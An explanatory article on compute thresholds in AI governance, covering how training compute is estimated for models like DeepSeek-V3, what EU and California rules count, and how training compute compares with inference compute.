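# Training compute, deployment compute, and compute thresholds as a tool of AI safety

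## What is training compute, and how can a rule be built on it?

Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic that computers carry out to produce an artificial intelligence (AI) model. According to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research institute Epoch AI, the largest language models now take about 10,000 times as much training compute as those of 2020. Since 2023, lawmakers in the United States and the European Union have used training compute to decide which models developers must test or report on. Others have proposed stricter rules that would ban training above a certain amount of compute or limit how much compute a company may use for AI research.

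These rules all assume that the amount of computation used to train a model is a rough guide to what the model can do, and so to the harm it could cause. Using the finished model also takes computation, which a rule about training compute doesn't count. Whether compute rules can make AI safer depends a good deal on how training compute relates to deployment compute, and on what the rules are meant to do.

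### What a model computes

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. Software cuts the input text into pieces called tokens, which are often parts of words. For example, "unbelievable" might become "un", "believ" and "able". The software turns each token into a list of numbers, multiplies these by the parameters, adds up the results, and repeats this through many layers. The result is a score for every token that could come next. After "The capital of France is", a good model gives "Paris" a high score. The software picks a token, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats the process to produce the next token.

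One such multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with 10 billion parameters needs about 20 billion FLOP to process a single token. (Some designs use only part of their parameters for any given token; these are the active parameters.)

FLOP measures an amount of computation and is easily confused with FLOP/s, which measures speed. A law journal article, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, likens the amount of compute to the distance a car has travelled; FLOP/s would then be the car's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which would perform 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week at its top speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s. At that speed, a single chip would need about a thousand years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, which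 is why developers use thousands of chips at once.

A rule can set a limit on either quantity. A limit in FLOP applies to the training of one model, whereas a limit in FLOP/s applies to a computing cluster, whatever its owner uses it for. Proposals for the second kind often use 10²⁰ FLOP/s. A cluster of that size, running at full capacity, would perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about 28 hours.

### Pre-training, post-training and inference

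A new model's parameters are close to random, so its predictions are useless. In pre-training, the first and usually longest phase of training, the developer runs a huge body of text through the model. At each point in the text, the software compares the model's prediction with the token that came next and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the right answer more likely. After trillions of comparisons, the model can continue a recipe, a legal contract or a computer program.

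Post-training is all the training that comes after pre-training. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as good answers to customers' questions. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, say at a mathematics problem, and the training process strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. In 2024 Heim and Koessler estimated that fine-tuning usually takes around 1% as much compute as pre-training. The highest share they knew of was 14%, apart from one small robotics model. Those figures are a poor guide to the present because they predate reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and get much of their skill from reinforcement learning. Post-training also matters more than its share of compute suggests, because it can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute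 would, according to estimates that Heim and Koessler cite.

Definitions of "training compute" differ on whether it includes post-training. Most published estimates cover only the final pre-training run, while the EU also counts the compute used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data.

Inference is running a trained model to get outputs. If a user asks for a packing list and the model produces 300 tokens, each token takes one pass through the model's parameters. This uses a tiny amount of compute compared with training, but a popular model may serve hundreds of millions of people. Over a model's working life, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, the total compute used for inference can exceed the training compute by several orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

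### Why people read compute as a sign of capability

Researchers measure a model's prediction error, called loss, on text that was not in its training data. When they plotted loss against training compute for models of many sizes, the points fell on a smooth curve. A scaling law is a formula fitted to such a curve. Developers can use it to predict how much the loss will fall if they increase compute and enlarge the model and its data in the right proportion. Each further gain requires several times more compute than the one before.

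Models with lower loss have also tended to do better on school examinations, programming tasks and tests of general knowledge. This pattern led to the scaling hypothesis, the view that more compute will keep producing more capable systems. Nobody knows how to list in advance everything a new model will be able to do, so governments were attracted to compute as a single figure that rose along with the whole range of abilities.

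However, inferring danger from compute takes several steps, each less reliable than the last. Compute predicts loss well, but loss predicts particular skills less well. During the development of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, the early models scored close to zero at arithmetic, and performance then jumped at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring rather than a sudden change in the model. They may be right, but regulators often care about the all-or-nothing result. Skills predict harm even less well, since harm also depends on who uses the model and how well other people can defend themselves. Heim and Koessler, who favour compute thresholds, call compute a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk.

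The compute needed to reach a given capability also falls over time as training methods improve, a trend called algorithmic progress. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites estimates that, for language models, this progress is equivalent to doubling the compute budget every nine months. Models trained with compute just below a fixed FLOP threshold therefore become more capable over time.

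### A ladder from 10²² to 10²⁷

The numbers in compute rules are easier to picture when each is matched to a model and a price. The training cost of Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, provides a rough price. Epoch AI estimates that training the model took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and lists it as the largest known run. In a separate estimate, Epoch AI found that the training took 246 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips and cost $490 million. Dividing the cost by the compute gives roughly $1 million per 10²⁴ FLOP.

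| Training compute (FLOP) | A model near this level | Cost of a run of exactly this size, at Grok 4's price |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² | A model from the development of GPT-3 (2 × 10²²) | $10,000 |
| 10²³ | GPT-3 | $100,000 |
| 10²⁴ | DeepSeek-V2 (1.0 × 10²⁴) | $1 million |
| 10²⁵ | GPT-4 (2.1 × 10²⁵), Llama 3.1-405B (3.8 × 10²⁵) | $10 million |
| 10²⁶ | Grok 3 (4.6 × 10²⁶) | $100 million |
| 10²⁷ | Probably the largest models of 2026 | $1 billion |

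The costs cover only chips and electricity. They leave out salaries, failed runs and the many experiments that come before a large run, and the developers of the older models paid more per operation than xAI did. The compute figures also vary in quality. GPT-3's place comes from Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models*, which gives only the rough scale, and the figures for DeepSeek-V2 up to Grok 3 come from an Epoch AI list that runs to about mid-2025. Epoch AI could estimate Llama 3.1's compute from the published size of the model and its data, but many companies no longer publish such details. When they don't, it often estimates compute from test scores. When it tried this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it started from a remark that training had cost a few tens of millions of dollars.

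The figure for the largest models is the least certain. Informal estimates put the largest models of 2026 a little above 10²⁷ FLOP. This is consistent with Epoch AI's estimate, updated in November 2026, that the training compute of leading language models grows fivefold each year. At that rate, a training run twice the size of Grok 4's was due by about the end of 2025.

At that pace, the leading developers' training compute grows tenfold roughly every 17 months, and other developers follow them. Epoch AI counted two models above 10²³ FLOP in 2020 and more than 40 released at that scale in 2023. By about mid-2025 it knew of 33 at or above 10²⁵. Any given amount of compute also gets cheaper, because a dollar spent on AI chips buys about 49% more performance each year. If nobody raises it, a threshold that once covered only a few very rich companies will come to cover many ordinary ones.

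The best-known legal thresholds are 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP counts as posing systemic risk unless its developer can show otherwise. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, but President Trump revoked the order on taking office in 2025. California lawmakers introduced AB 1 on 7 December 2026. The bill would toughen the state's existing law on advanced AI and set the threshold for model size at 10²⁵ FLOP (Mowshowitz, 2026, *RTFB*).

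### What drew regulators to compute

The case for using compute in this way is older than most of these laws. Heim and Koessler name Anderljung and colleagues (2023) and Sastry and colleagues (2024) among the few earlier works that treated computing power as a way for governments to regulate AI. In their own paper, they explain in detail why the measure is convenient.

A rule can be built on training compute partly because it is a number. Officials can disagree for months about whether a model is "advanced" or "dangerous", but a developer knows how many chips it used, how fast they ran and for how long. There is still no agreed standard for calculating the total, but the remaining disagreements matter less than one might expect because training compute grows several times over each year.

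Timing matters at least as much. A developer has to plan a large run in advance, so it can estimate the total compute before training starts, and a regulator can learn about the model before it exists. Tests for dangerous skills can't be run until there is a model to test. The number of users, another sign of how much harm a faulty model could do, is known only after release. Heim and Koessler accept that measured capabilities and direct estimates of risk are better proxies for danger than compute, but argue that they take much more work and come too late to serve as an initial filter.

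Large training runs also need thousands of specialised processors, which are expensive, scarce and hard to hide. A cloud company that rents them out can confirm roughly how much computation a customer bought without seeing the customer's code or data. A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP doesn't affect universities and small firms, because they can't afford to train at that scale. A developer that uses less compute to stay under the threshold will get a weaker model with the same methods, but methods are improving quickly, which makes this less of a deterrent.

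### Three uses of a compute rule

So far "compute rule" has covered several quite different policies. They use the same unit, and often the same threshold, but for different purposes.

A filter threshold is a level of compute above which a model or its developer comes under duties such as testing, reporting or guarding the model against theft. The EU's threshold is one. Developers may legally cross it, and authorities use it to decide which models to examine. Heim and Koessler defend using compute as a filter but say it should generally not determine which safeguards a model ultimately needs. A filter can tolerate a fair number of mistakes. If it catches a harmless model, the developer pays for some unnecessary tests, and if it misses a dangerous one, the regulator can lower the threshold or add a second criterion.

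A training ceiling is a level of compute above which training is forbidden. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a worldwide "pause button" of this kind, with tamper-proof limits built into chips, a register of chip owners, and controls on chip production and export. They prefer compute to capability tests as the trigger because no set of tests can cover dangers that nobody has thought of. A ceiling protects people only if runs below it cannot produce dangerous models, a much stricter condition than a filter has to meet. Al Ramiah and colleagues concede that better methods would soon make any fixed ceiling outdated, and they want an expert panel to keep revising it.

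Research limits are meant to control the pace of progress across a whole company. A research compute limit restricts the share of a developer's total compute that may go to building more capable AI, including training, experiments and running AI agents that do research. A deployment lag requires the developer to wait before using a new model in its own AI research. Another California bill, SB 27, introduced on 7 December 2026, contains both, though the percentage and the length of the wait are still blank. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who support the bill and have advised one of its co-sponsors, write in *Analyzing SB 27* that it would apply to developers that spent over $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past year and have trained at least one model above the familiar threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

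The policies rest on different assumptions, so evidence against one may not be evidence against another. Suppose that a company trains a dangerous model with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A ceiling at 10²⁵ FLOP would have failed at its purpose, which was to prevent such a model. A filter at the same level would have missed the model, which is a reason to move the threshold. A cap on all of a company's research compute would constrain the company just as much as before, whatever the size of the model. SB 27's cap might not, because it exempts models below 10²⁵ FLOP. Lifland and colleagues name that exemption as one of their two main worries about the bill.

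A company with many kinds of chips could divide them between research and customer service in a way that makes its research share look small. Lifland and colleagues also find this weakness in SB 27. It would badly undermine a limit on research compute but would not affect a filter based on the size of a single training run.

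## How is the compute behind a model counted?

Developers estimate a model's training compute either from the size of the model and its data or from the number of chips and how long they ran. Both methods take a few multiplications. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published enough about its DeepSeek-V3 language model, released in December 2024, for anyone to try both, and the results agree well. People disagree much more about which computation to include in the total.

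### From parameters and tokens

The forward pass, in which a model reads a token, costs about 2 FLOP per active parameter. Training adds a backward pass, in which the software works from the last layer to the first to find out how each parameter contributed to the error. Every layer needs two calculations for this. One shows how the error depends on the layer's parameters, so that the software can correct them. The other shows how the error depends on the layer's inputs, which the layer before needs for its own correction. Each takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so the backward pass costs 4 FLOP per parameter and the two passes together cost 6. With N for the number of active parameters and D for the number of training tokens, the training compute C is roughly

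C = 6ND

Parameters that a developer freezes during later training cost 4 FLOP instead of 6, because nobody needs a correction for them.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek, 2024) gives both inputs. The model has 671 billion parameters, but most sit in sub-networks called experts, and each token passes through only a few of these, so only 37 billion parameters are active per token. DeepSeek pre-trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens. The estimate is therefore 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

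If N were all 671 billion parameters, the formula would give 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 18 times too high and far above the threshold. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use the total number of parameters in the formula, but offer it only for some "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token.

The formula leaves out most of the compute used for attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to the ones before it. Attention compares tokens with one another as well as multiplying by parameters, and the number of comparisons grows with the length of the text. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng et al., 2025) puts the model's training compute at 250 billion FLOP per token for texts of 4,096 tokens, compared with 222 billion from the formula. The higher figure raises the total to 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

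An error of 13% hardly matters for a threshold, but the error grows with the length of the text. If the missing 28 billion FLOP per token rises in proportion to length, it reaches about 900 billion at 131,072 tokens, four times what the formula counts. So far developers have done little of their training on such long texts. *Training Compute Thresholds: Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an outside study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, checked the formula on Meta's Llama 3.1-405B. About 5% of that model's training used texts of 131,000 tokens. A detailed count gave 4.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the simple formula gave 3.8 × 10²⁵, about 6% less.

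### From chips and hours

The other method multiplies the number of chips used by how long they ran, their peak speed, and their utilisation, which is the average share of that peak they achieved.

DeepSeek used 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips and reports 2.664 million chip-hours of pre-training, or 54 days. Zhao and colleagues' figures imply a peak of about 989 trillion FLOP/s per chip for 16-bit arithmetic. At full speed, the chips would have performed 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in that time. The formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴, which implies 35% utilisation, or 39% with attention included. Zhao and colleagues report 38.9%, and also 43.7% for the same training on the same chips. The higher figure counts every possible comparison between tokens, including the half that a language model doesn't need because a token can draw only on earlier ones.

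DeepSeek's figures are therefore consistent, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Engineers calculate utilisation by multiplying FLOP per token by tokens per second and dividing by peak speed, so putting DeepSeek's utilisation into the hardware method mostly gives back DeepSeek's own operation count. An independent check has to assume a utilisation. The Commission's worked examples assume 50%, which would give 4.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-V3, 1.4 times the formula's result.

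That gap is typical. Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models and found that the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They want developers to report both results and regulators to use the geometric mean (the square root of the product), which would put DeepSeek-V3 at 3.9 × 10²⁴. The Commission lets a developer choose any method as long as it believes the result is accurate to within 30%, and says it should document its assumptions.

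"Utilisation" is also easy to misread, because monitoring software often uses it for the share of time in which a chip was doing anything at all. That share can be close to 100% in a run that achieves 39% of peak speed. Peak speed depends on the number format. DeepSeek did most of its multiplications with 8-bit numbers, which the chips can in theory process twice as fast as 16-bit ones. Someone who used the 8-bit peak and assumed 50% utilisation would estimate 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly three times the formula's result and just short of the EU threshold.

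The hardware method works for any kind of training. The Commission uses it to estimate about 10²³ FLOP for an image generator whose developer had disclosed 200,000 hours on A100 chips, without needing to know how the model works. But chip-hours include everything run on the chips, so if a rule counts one activity and exempts another, a developer that ran both on the same chips can't separate them afterwards. The developer's records also don't cover computation on someone else's chips, for example when it pays to use another company's model to write training data.

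### Which computation belongs in the total

DeepSeek's figure of 2.788 million chip-hours for training covers pre-training, extending the model to handle longer texts, and post-training. The company notes that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments. Whether a regulator should accept such omissions depends on the purpose of the count, and officials and researchers have made different choices about what to include.

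Under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer checking its model against the 10²⁵ threshold should generally include all compute that contributed to the model's abilities. The guidelines are not binding, as the Commission's *General FAQ* explains, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Erben and colleagues propose a narrower test, which counts computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters or produces training material that depends on that model's current state.

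California's SB 53, which AB 1 would toughen, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer, but the definition gives no further detail.

| Item | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed runs | Excluded if people only learned from them | Excluded | Not mentioned |
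| Experiments | Excluded | Excluded | Not mentioned |
| Synthetic data | Included unless the data is public | Excluded if other models could reuse it | Not mentioned |
| Training a teacher model | Excluded | Usually excluded | Not mentioned |
| Fine-tuning | Included | Included | Included |
| Reinforcement learning | Included under the general rule | Included | Included |
| Text generated for reinforcement learning | Included under the general rule | Included | Unclear |
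| Merged models | Compute behind all the combined parameters | Shared base once, plus the separate training | Unclear |
| Low-precision arithmetic | Same weight as any other | Same weight, with an exception for 1-bit models | Covers integer operations too |

**Failed runs.** The Commission exempts compute that improved a model only through lessons learned by people. That would normally cover an abandoned run, although the guidelines don't mention one. Erben and colleagues count only the final run and exclude discarded branches. Counting is harder when a run goes wrong halfway and the developer returns to a saved copy and repeats a week of training. The lost week didn't shape the final parameters, but a count based on chip-hours will include it unless someone subtracts it. DeepSeek reports that it never had to return to a saved copy.

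**Experiments** can take substantial compute even for one design decision. Before using 8-bit arithmetic on DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek tested it on two smaller models, training them on roughly a trillion tokens. The larger resembled DeepSeek-V2, which has 21 billion active parameters, so training it took about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP. DeepSeek also trained a 16-bit version for comparison, and the two larger runs alone used about 8% as much compute as DeepSeek-V3's pre-training. Erben and colleagues leave experiments out because they see the results as general knowledge, much like the published work that every developer builds on. Leaving them out is reasonable if the count is meant to indicate what one model can do, but it would make no sense for a limit on research compute, which is meant to cover experiments.

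**Synthetic data.** The Commission and the study it commissioned disagree here. If a developer trains on machine-written text that isn't public, the Commission wants it to count the computation used to produce that text, including any text it discarded. A developer that generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten should count the computation for all 100. Public synthetic data is exempt because developers may be unable to tell it from other public data.

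Erben and colleagues would exclude the compute used to generate synthetic data if another model could use that data equally well. They argue that auditors can hardly tell which model wrote a text, and they don't want the rule to favour companies that buy such data over companies that make it. They acknowledge that the main problem with their position is that the AI Act's recitals list synthetic data generation among the activities that count.

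They do count the compute used to generate data that is useful only to the model in training. Their example is AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 program from Google's DeepMind that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP, while training on that move took about 10¹¹. Leaving out the compute used to play the games would have missed more than 99% of the total.

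**A teacher's compute.** In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". DeepSeek post-trained DeepSeek-V3 this way, using a model from its R1 reasoning series as the teacher. The Commission exempts the compute used to train the teacher, but its rule on synthetic data still counts the compute used to run the teacher to generate private training text. Erben and colleagues also count the compute used to run a fixed teacher if its outputs are specific to the student. They add the teacher's training compute only if the two models are trained together.

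Not all lawyers read the guidelines this way. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) interprets them to mean that a distilled model's total includes the compute used to train the original model. That reading is hard to reconcile with the exemption. The exemption is generous, since a student can inherit much of the ability of a teacher trained with ten times the compute while its own total stays low.

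All three approaches count fine-tuning. Erben and colleagues estimate that Meta used 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP to fine-tune Llama 3.1-405B with example answers, about 1% of pre-training compute, which is typical. They had to guess the number of examples at each step. They would let developers skip detailed records for activities that together use less than 20% of total compute, unless a regulator asks for the records.

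Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that fine-tunes or otherwise modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For DeepSeek-V3, that would be about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or some 890,000 chip-hours at the speed DeepSeek achieved. Few companies adapting a model for their own customers would come near that amount.

**Reinforcement learning.** SB 53 mentions reinforcement learning explicitly. The Commission's guidelines don't, but they count any computation that updates the model's parameters. Generating text can take most of the compute used in reinforcement learning. The model uses about 2 FLOP per active parameter to generate a token, and training on that token takes another 6. If the developer trains once on everything the model writes, generation makes up a quarter of the compute. If the developer keeps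 only one attempt in ten, generation takes 20 FLOP per active parameter for every token kept and makes up 77% of the compute.

Erben and colleagues would count the compute used to generate a model's attempts during reinforcement learning, because those attempts depend on the model's current state. The European Commission's rule on private synthetic data also covers this compute, including for rejected attempts, but the Commission exempts the training of the reward models that score the attempts. In California's SB 53, "reinforcement learning" could cover the whole process or only the updates to the model.

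Generation also makes the hardware method less reliable. Zhao and colleagues explain that when a model writes one token at a time, the chips soon spend more time waiting for data from memory than calculating. Applying the utilisation rate from pre-training to those hours will therefore overestimate the number of operations.

**Merged models.** Developers sometimes combine the parameters of several models into one. The Commission adds up the training compute behind all of them, and applies the same rule when a developer starts a new model from existing parameters. Erben and colleagues count a shared starting model once and add the separate training of each version. When existing models are combined as experts in a new model, however, they would count only the compute of the largest component. If a company built such a model from ten others trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP each, its training compute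 would be 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP under the Commission's rule and 9 × 10²⁴ under theirs. They concede that a company could hide compute this way, but say there is no evidence that anyone does.

**Low-precision arithmetic.** The Commission counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one, rather than as half, although it works with coarser numbers. DeepSeek's tests support this, since the losses of its trial models in the two formats differed by less than 0.25%. A developer that switches to 8-bit numbers can do the same number of operations sooner and more cheaply, but gets about the same model.

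Compute is harder to count for one-bit models because they replace most multiplications with simple additions. Erben and colleagues suggest counting the operations performed, then estimate that the 6 in the formula might fall to 0.16. But they get that figure by comparing how much energy the operations use, not how many there are. A regulator that adopted it would divide the compute counted for one-bit models by nearly 40 while making no reduction for 8-bit models.

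### One model on both sides of the threshold

Suppose a company trains a model with 50 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens. The formula gives 9.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the EU's threshold. Two trillion of those tokens are synthetic. They came from the company's own larger model, which has 100 billion active parameters, and the company kept one in five of the tokens that model generated. The larger model therefore generated 10 trillion tokens at 200 billion FLOP each, which took 2.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

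Under the Commission's guidelines, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁵, and the EU presumes that the model poses systemic risk. Under Erben and colleagues' proposal, the synthetic text doesn't count, because the company could have used it to train any model, and the total stays at 9.0 × 10²⁴. Publishing the synthetic data would also bring the total below the threshold under the Commission's guidelines, without changing what the model can do.

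The permitted error is larger than the disputed amount. A developer that reports 9.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP may be off by 30%, so the true figure could be as high as 1.17 × 10²⁵. This error is acceptable for a threshold used as a filter, but a training ceiling would need tighter definitions, because the same accounting choice would decide whether the developer had broken the law.

### Estimates from outside

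Outsiders can estimate a model's compute fairly closely when its developer publishes the main facts. *Training Compute Thresholds: Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* cites a 2022 analysis by Epoch AI staff and colleagues, who found that the two methods differed by at most a factor of two, even when they had to guess some inputs. The effect of a bad guess depends on which input is missing.

If DeepSeek had published only its chip-hours, an outsider would have had to guess the utilisation. Erben and colleagues give a usual range of 20% to 60%, which would put DeepSeek-V3's training compute between 1.9 × 10²⁴ and 5.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An outsider who didn't know the number format either would also have to allow for the doubled peak speed, which would raise the upper end to 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The range would then be sixfold and include the EU threshold.

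Guessing the amount of data is riskier. A common rule of thumb, known as Chinchilla after a DeepMind model, is that developers get the best result for their compute with about 20 training tokens per parameter. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies it to DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion total parameters. This gives 13.4 trillion tokens, close to the actual 14.8 trillion, and an estimate of 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 12% below the result from DeepSeek's own figures. But the rule comes from dense models, and it was not obvious that it should apply to total rather than active parameters. Using the 37 billion active parameters would have given 0.74 trillion tokens and an estimate 20 times too low. Developers of small models often ignore the rule. One model in the Commission's examples has 600 million parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, or 60,000 per parameter.

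Estimates of compute based on cost depend on the assumed price of a chip-hour. The same paper estimated that DeepSeek-V3 cost $2.9 million to train, while DeepSeek reported $5.6 million, even though their chip-hour figures were only about 10% apart. Most of the difference came from the assumed price. Epoch AI based its figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on a remark about cost, which leaves both the budget and the price per chip-hour uncertain.

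When developers publish nothing useful, Epoch AI's estimates from test scores are often the best available. These estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so an estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP could mean a true figure between 0.9 × 10²⁵ and 4.4 × 10²⁵, and some errors will be larger. Epoch AI also tested the method on open developers, and secretive ones may differ. For example, if a company relies heavily on distillation, its model will probably score better than its own training compute would suggest, and the estimate will be too high.

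Leaving out post-training can also noticeably lower the compute figure. Erben and colleagues cite an outside estimate that post-training took about 20% of the compute for DeepSeek-R1.

These errors often don't matter for the largest models. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, could be ten times too high and the model would still be well above the EU's threshold. But if the estimate were five times too high, the model would not exceed SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP.

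## How is a language model's compute divided between training and deployment?

A legal count of training compute covers only part of the computation used to develop and run a model. The developer runs experiments before the count begins, and customers use the model long after it ends. A hypothetical model with 100 billion active parameters and 20 trillion training tokens can illustrate how these parts compare. By the formula 6ND, its pre-training takes 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just above the EU's threshold.

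Researchers developing a language model first try out designs and data mixtures on small models, then repeat the promising ones at larger sizes to check that nothing breaks. The last of these tests are often called derisking runs, and Epoch AI leaves them out when it estimates the cost of a final training run. Pre-training is a single job that occupies thousands of closely linked chips for months. Post-training then turns the result into a usable product. At deployment, the developer loads copies of the finished parameters onto many separate groups of chips, each handling different requests. These groups don't need to be in the same building. Ord (2025) points out in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that inference therefore doesn't need the huge centralised data centres that large pre-training runs do.

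### When serving overtakes training

Each token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter when a model is in use, compared with 6 in training. If N is the number of active parameters, D the number of training tokens and T the number of tokens the model has processed since its release, then

pre-training compute = 6ND

inference compute = 2NT

Regardless of the model's size, deployment compute exceeds pre-training compute once the model has processed more than three times as many tokens in deployment as it was trained on. The two are equal at T = 3D, where T is the number of deployment tokens and D is the number of training tokens.

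The imaginary model reaches that point at 60 trillion tokens. If 100 million people each use 2,000 tokens a day, input and output combined, it will get there in 300 days. A model with few users may never reach it.

The rule compares operations. For a company that pays for chips by the hour, serving catches up with training sooner, because chips achieve lower utilisation when they generate text. If utilisation is a third of what it was in pre-training, serving will have taken as much chip time as training after D tokens, or 20 trillion here. Many requests begin with the same long instructions, and developers can delay the break-even point by storing and reusing the results of processing them. Heavy post-training also delays it, because serving then has more compute to match. If post-training takes as much compute as pre-training, the break-even point in operations moves from 3D to 6D tokens.

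*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* allows that inference could exceed training by several orders of magnitude over a model's life. Under the rule, the imaginary model would have to process 6,000 trillion tokens for inference to reach 100 times pre-training, which would take its 100 million users 82 years. Only a model with far more use or much less training data could reach that ratio before its developer replaced it.

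### Smaller models, trained for longer

A developer with a fixed amount of training compute can spend it on a large model that sees little data or a small model that sees a lot. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models to find the best balance. They fitted the loss L to a formula of this form:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that no model can remove. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the training data grows. The exponents α and β are similar, so parameters and data should grow at about the same rate. With ten times the compute, both should grow roughly 3.2 times. This is the source of the Chinchilla rule of about 20 tokens per parameter. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, and it beat Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with four times the parameters and a similar training budget.

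Substituting D = 20N into C = 6ND gives the recommended number of parameters, N = √(C/120). For 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, that is about 316 billion parameters, trained on 6.3 trillion tokens. The imaginary model has less than a third as many parameters and is trained on more than three times as much data.

Hoffmann and colleagues minimised the loss for a given amount of training compute, without counting the compute needed to serve the model. Sardana and colleagues later included it, looking for the model size that reaches a chosen loss with the least total compute. That total is about 6ND + 2NT FLOP, where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and T is the number of tokens processed in deployment. The more tokens a developer expects to serve, the more compute it saves by choosing a smaller model, even though a smaller model needs more training data to reach the same loss.

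Suppose a model that followed the Chinchilla recipe, with 240 billion parameters and trained on 5 trillion tokens, would have been exactly as good as the imaginary model.

| | Chinchilla recipe | Smaller model, trained for longer |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 240 billion | 100 billion |
| Training tokens | 5 trillion | 20 trillion |
| Pre-training compute (FLOP) | 7.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
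| Compute per token served (FLOP) | 4.8 × 10¹¹ | 2.0 × 10¹¹ |
| Total after serving 60 trillion tokens (FLOP) | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 2.4 × 10²⁵ |

The smaller model takes two-thirds more compute to train, but its total compute is lower once it has served more than about 17 trillion tokens. At 60 trillion tokens, it has used a third less in total than the larger model. The smaller model is above the EU's threshold, while the larger, equally capable model is below it. A developer that cared more about staying below the threshold than about serving costs could choose the larger model.

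Developers now train much smaller models for a given amount of compute than they used to. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compared the size of published models with the Chinchilla optimum for their training compute. The work was done during a fellowship with the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. On the fitted trend, the ratio of model size to the optimum is multiplied by 0.58 each year, so it halves about every 15 months. At a given amount of compute, a smaller model is trained on proportionately more tokens, so the number of tokens per parameter roughly triples each year.

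Part of that trend probably comes from the adoption of models that divide their parameters into experts, for which Ruiloba Portilla counted only the active parameters. DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters, about 22% of the optimum for its compute, but its 671 billion total parameters are four times the optimum. As more developers adopted such designs, active parameters would have fallen relative to the optimum even if nobody had set out to train smaller models. Having fewer active parameters still reduces the compute needed to serve a model, since the operations per token depend on them.

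It is unclear how much further this can go. Sardana and colleagues trained small models on up to 10,000 tokens per parameter, and the models were still improving with more data. Ruiloba Portilla also cites de Vries's estimate that the practical limit is around 30% of the Chinchilla-optimal size, and a finding by Huang and colleagues that models below a critical size can't learn rare and complex tasks even with unlimited data, because common tasks use up their capacity.

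Distillation is another way to get a model that takes less compute to run. According to a 2025 essay by Epoch AI and staff of Google DeepMind, Meta used Behemoth, the largest of its Llama 4 models, as the teacher for the mid-sized and small ones. With distillation, most of the training compute can go into one model and most of the inference compute into another.

### The growth of reinforcement learning

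When the EU drafted its AI Act, pre-training made up 90% to 99% of a model's training compute, according to Epoch AI. Reasoning models lowered that share. OpenAI released the first well-known one, o1, in late 2024. Epoch AI's best guess is that o1's reasoning training took less than 10% of the compute OpenAI had used to pre-train GPT-4o, the model o1 was probably based on. For DeepSeek's R1-Zero, released in January 2025, reinforcement learning took about a fifth as much compute as pre-training. Reinforcement learning raised the model's score on a hard mathematics contest from 10% to 71%, which explains why developers wanted to do more of it.

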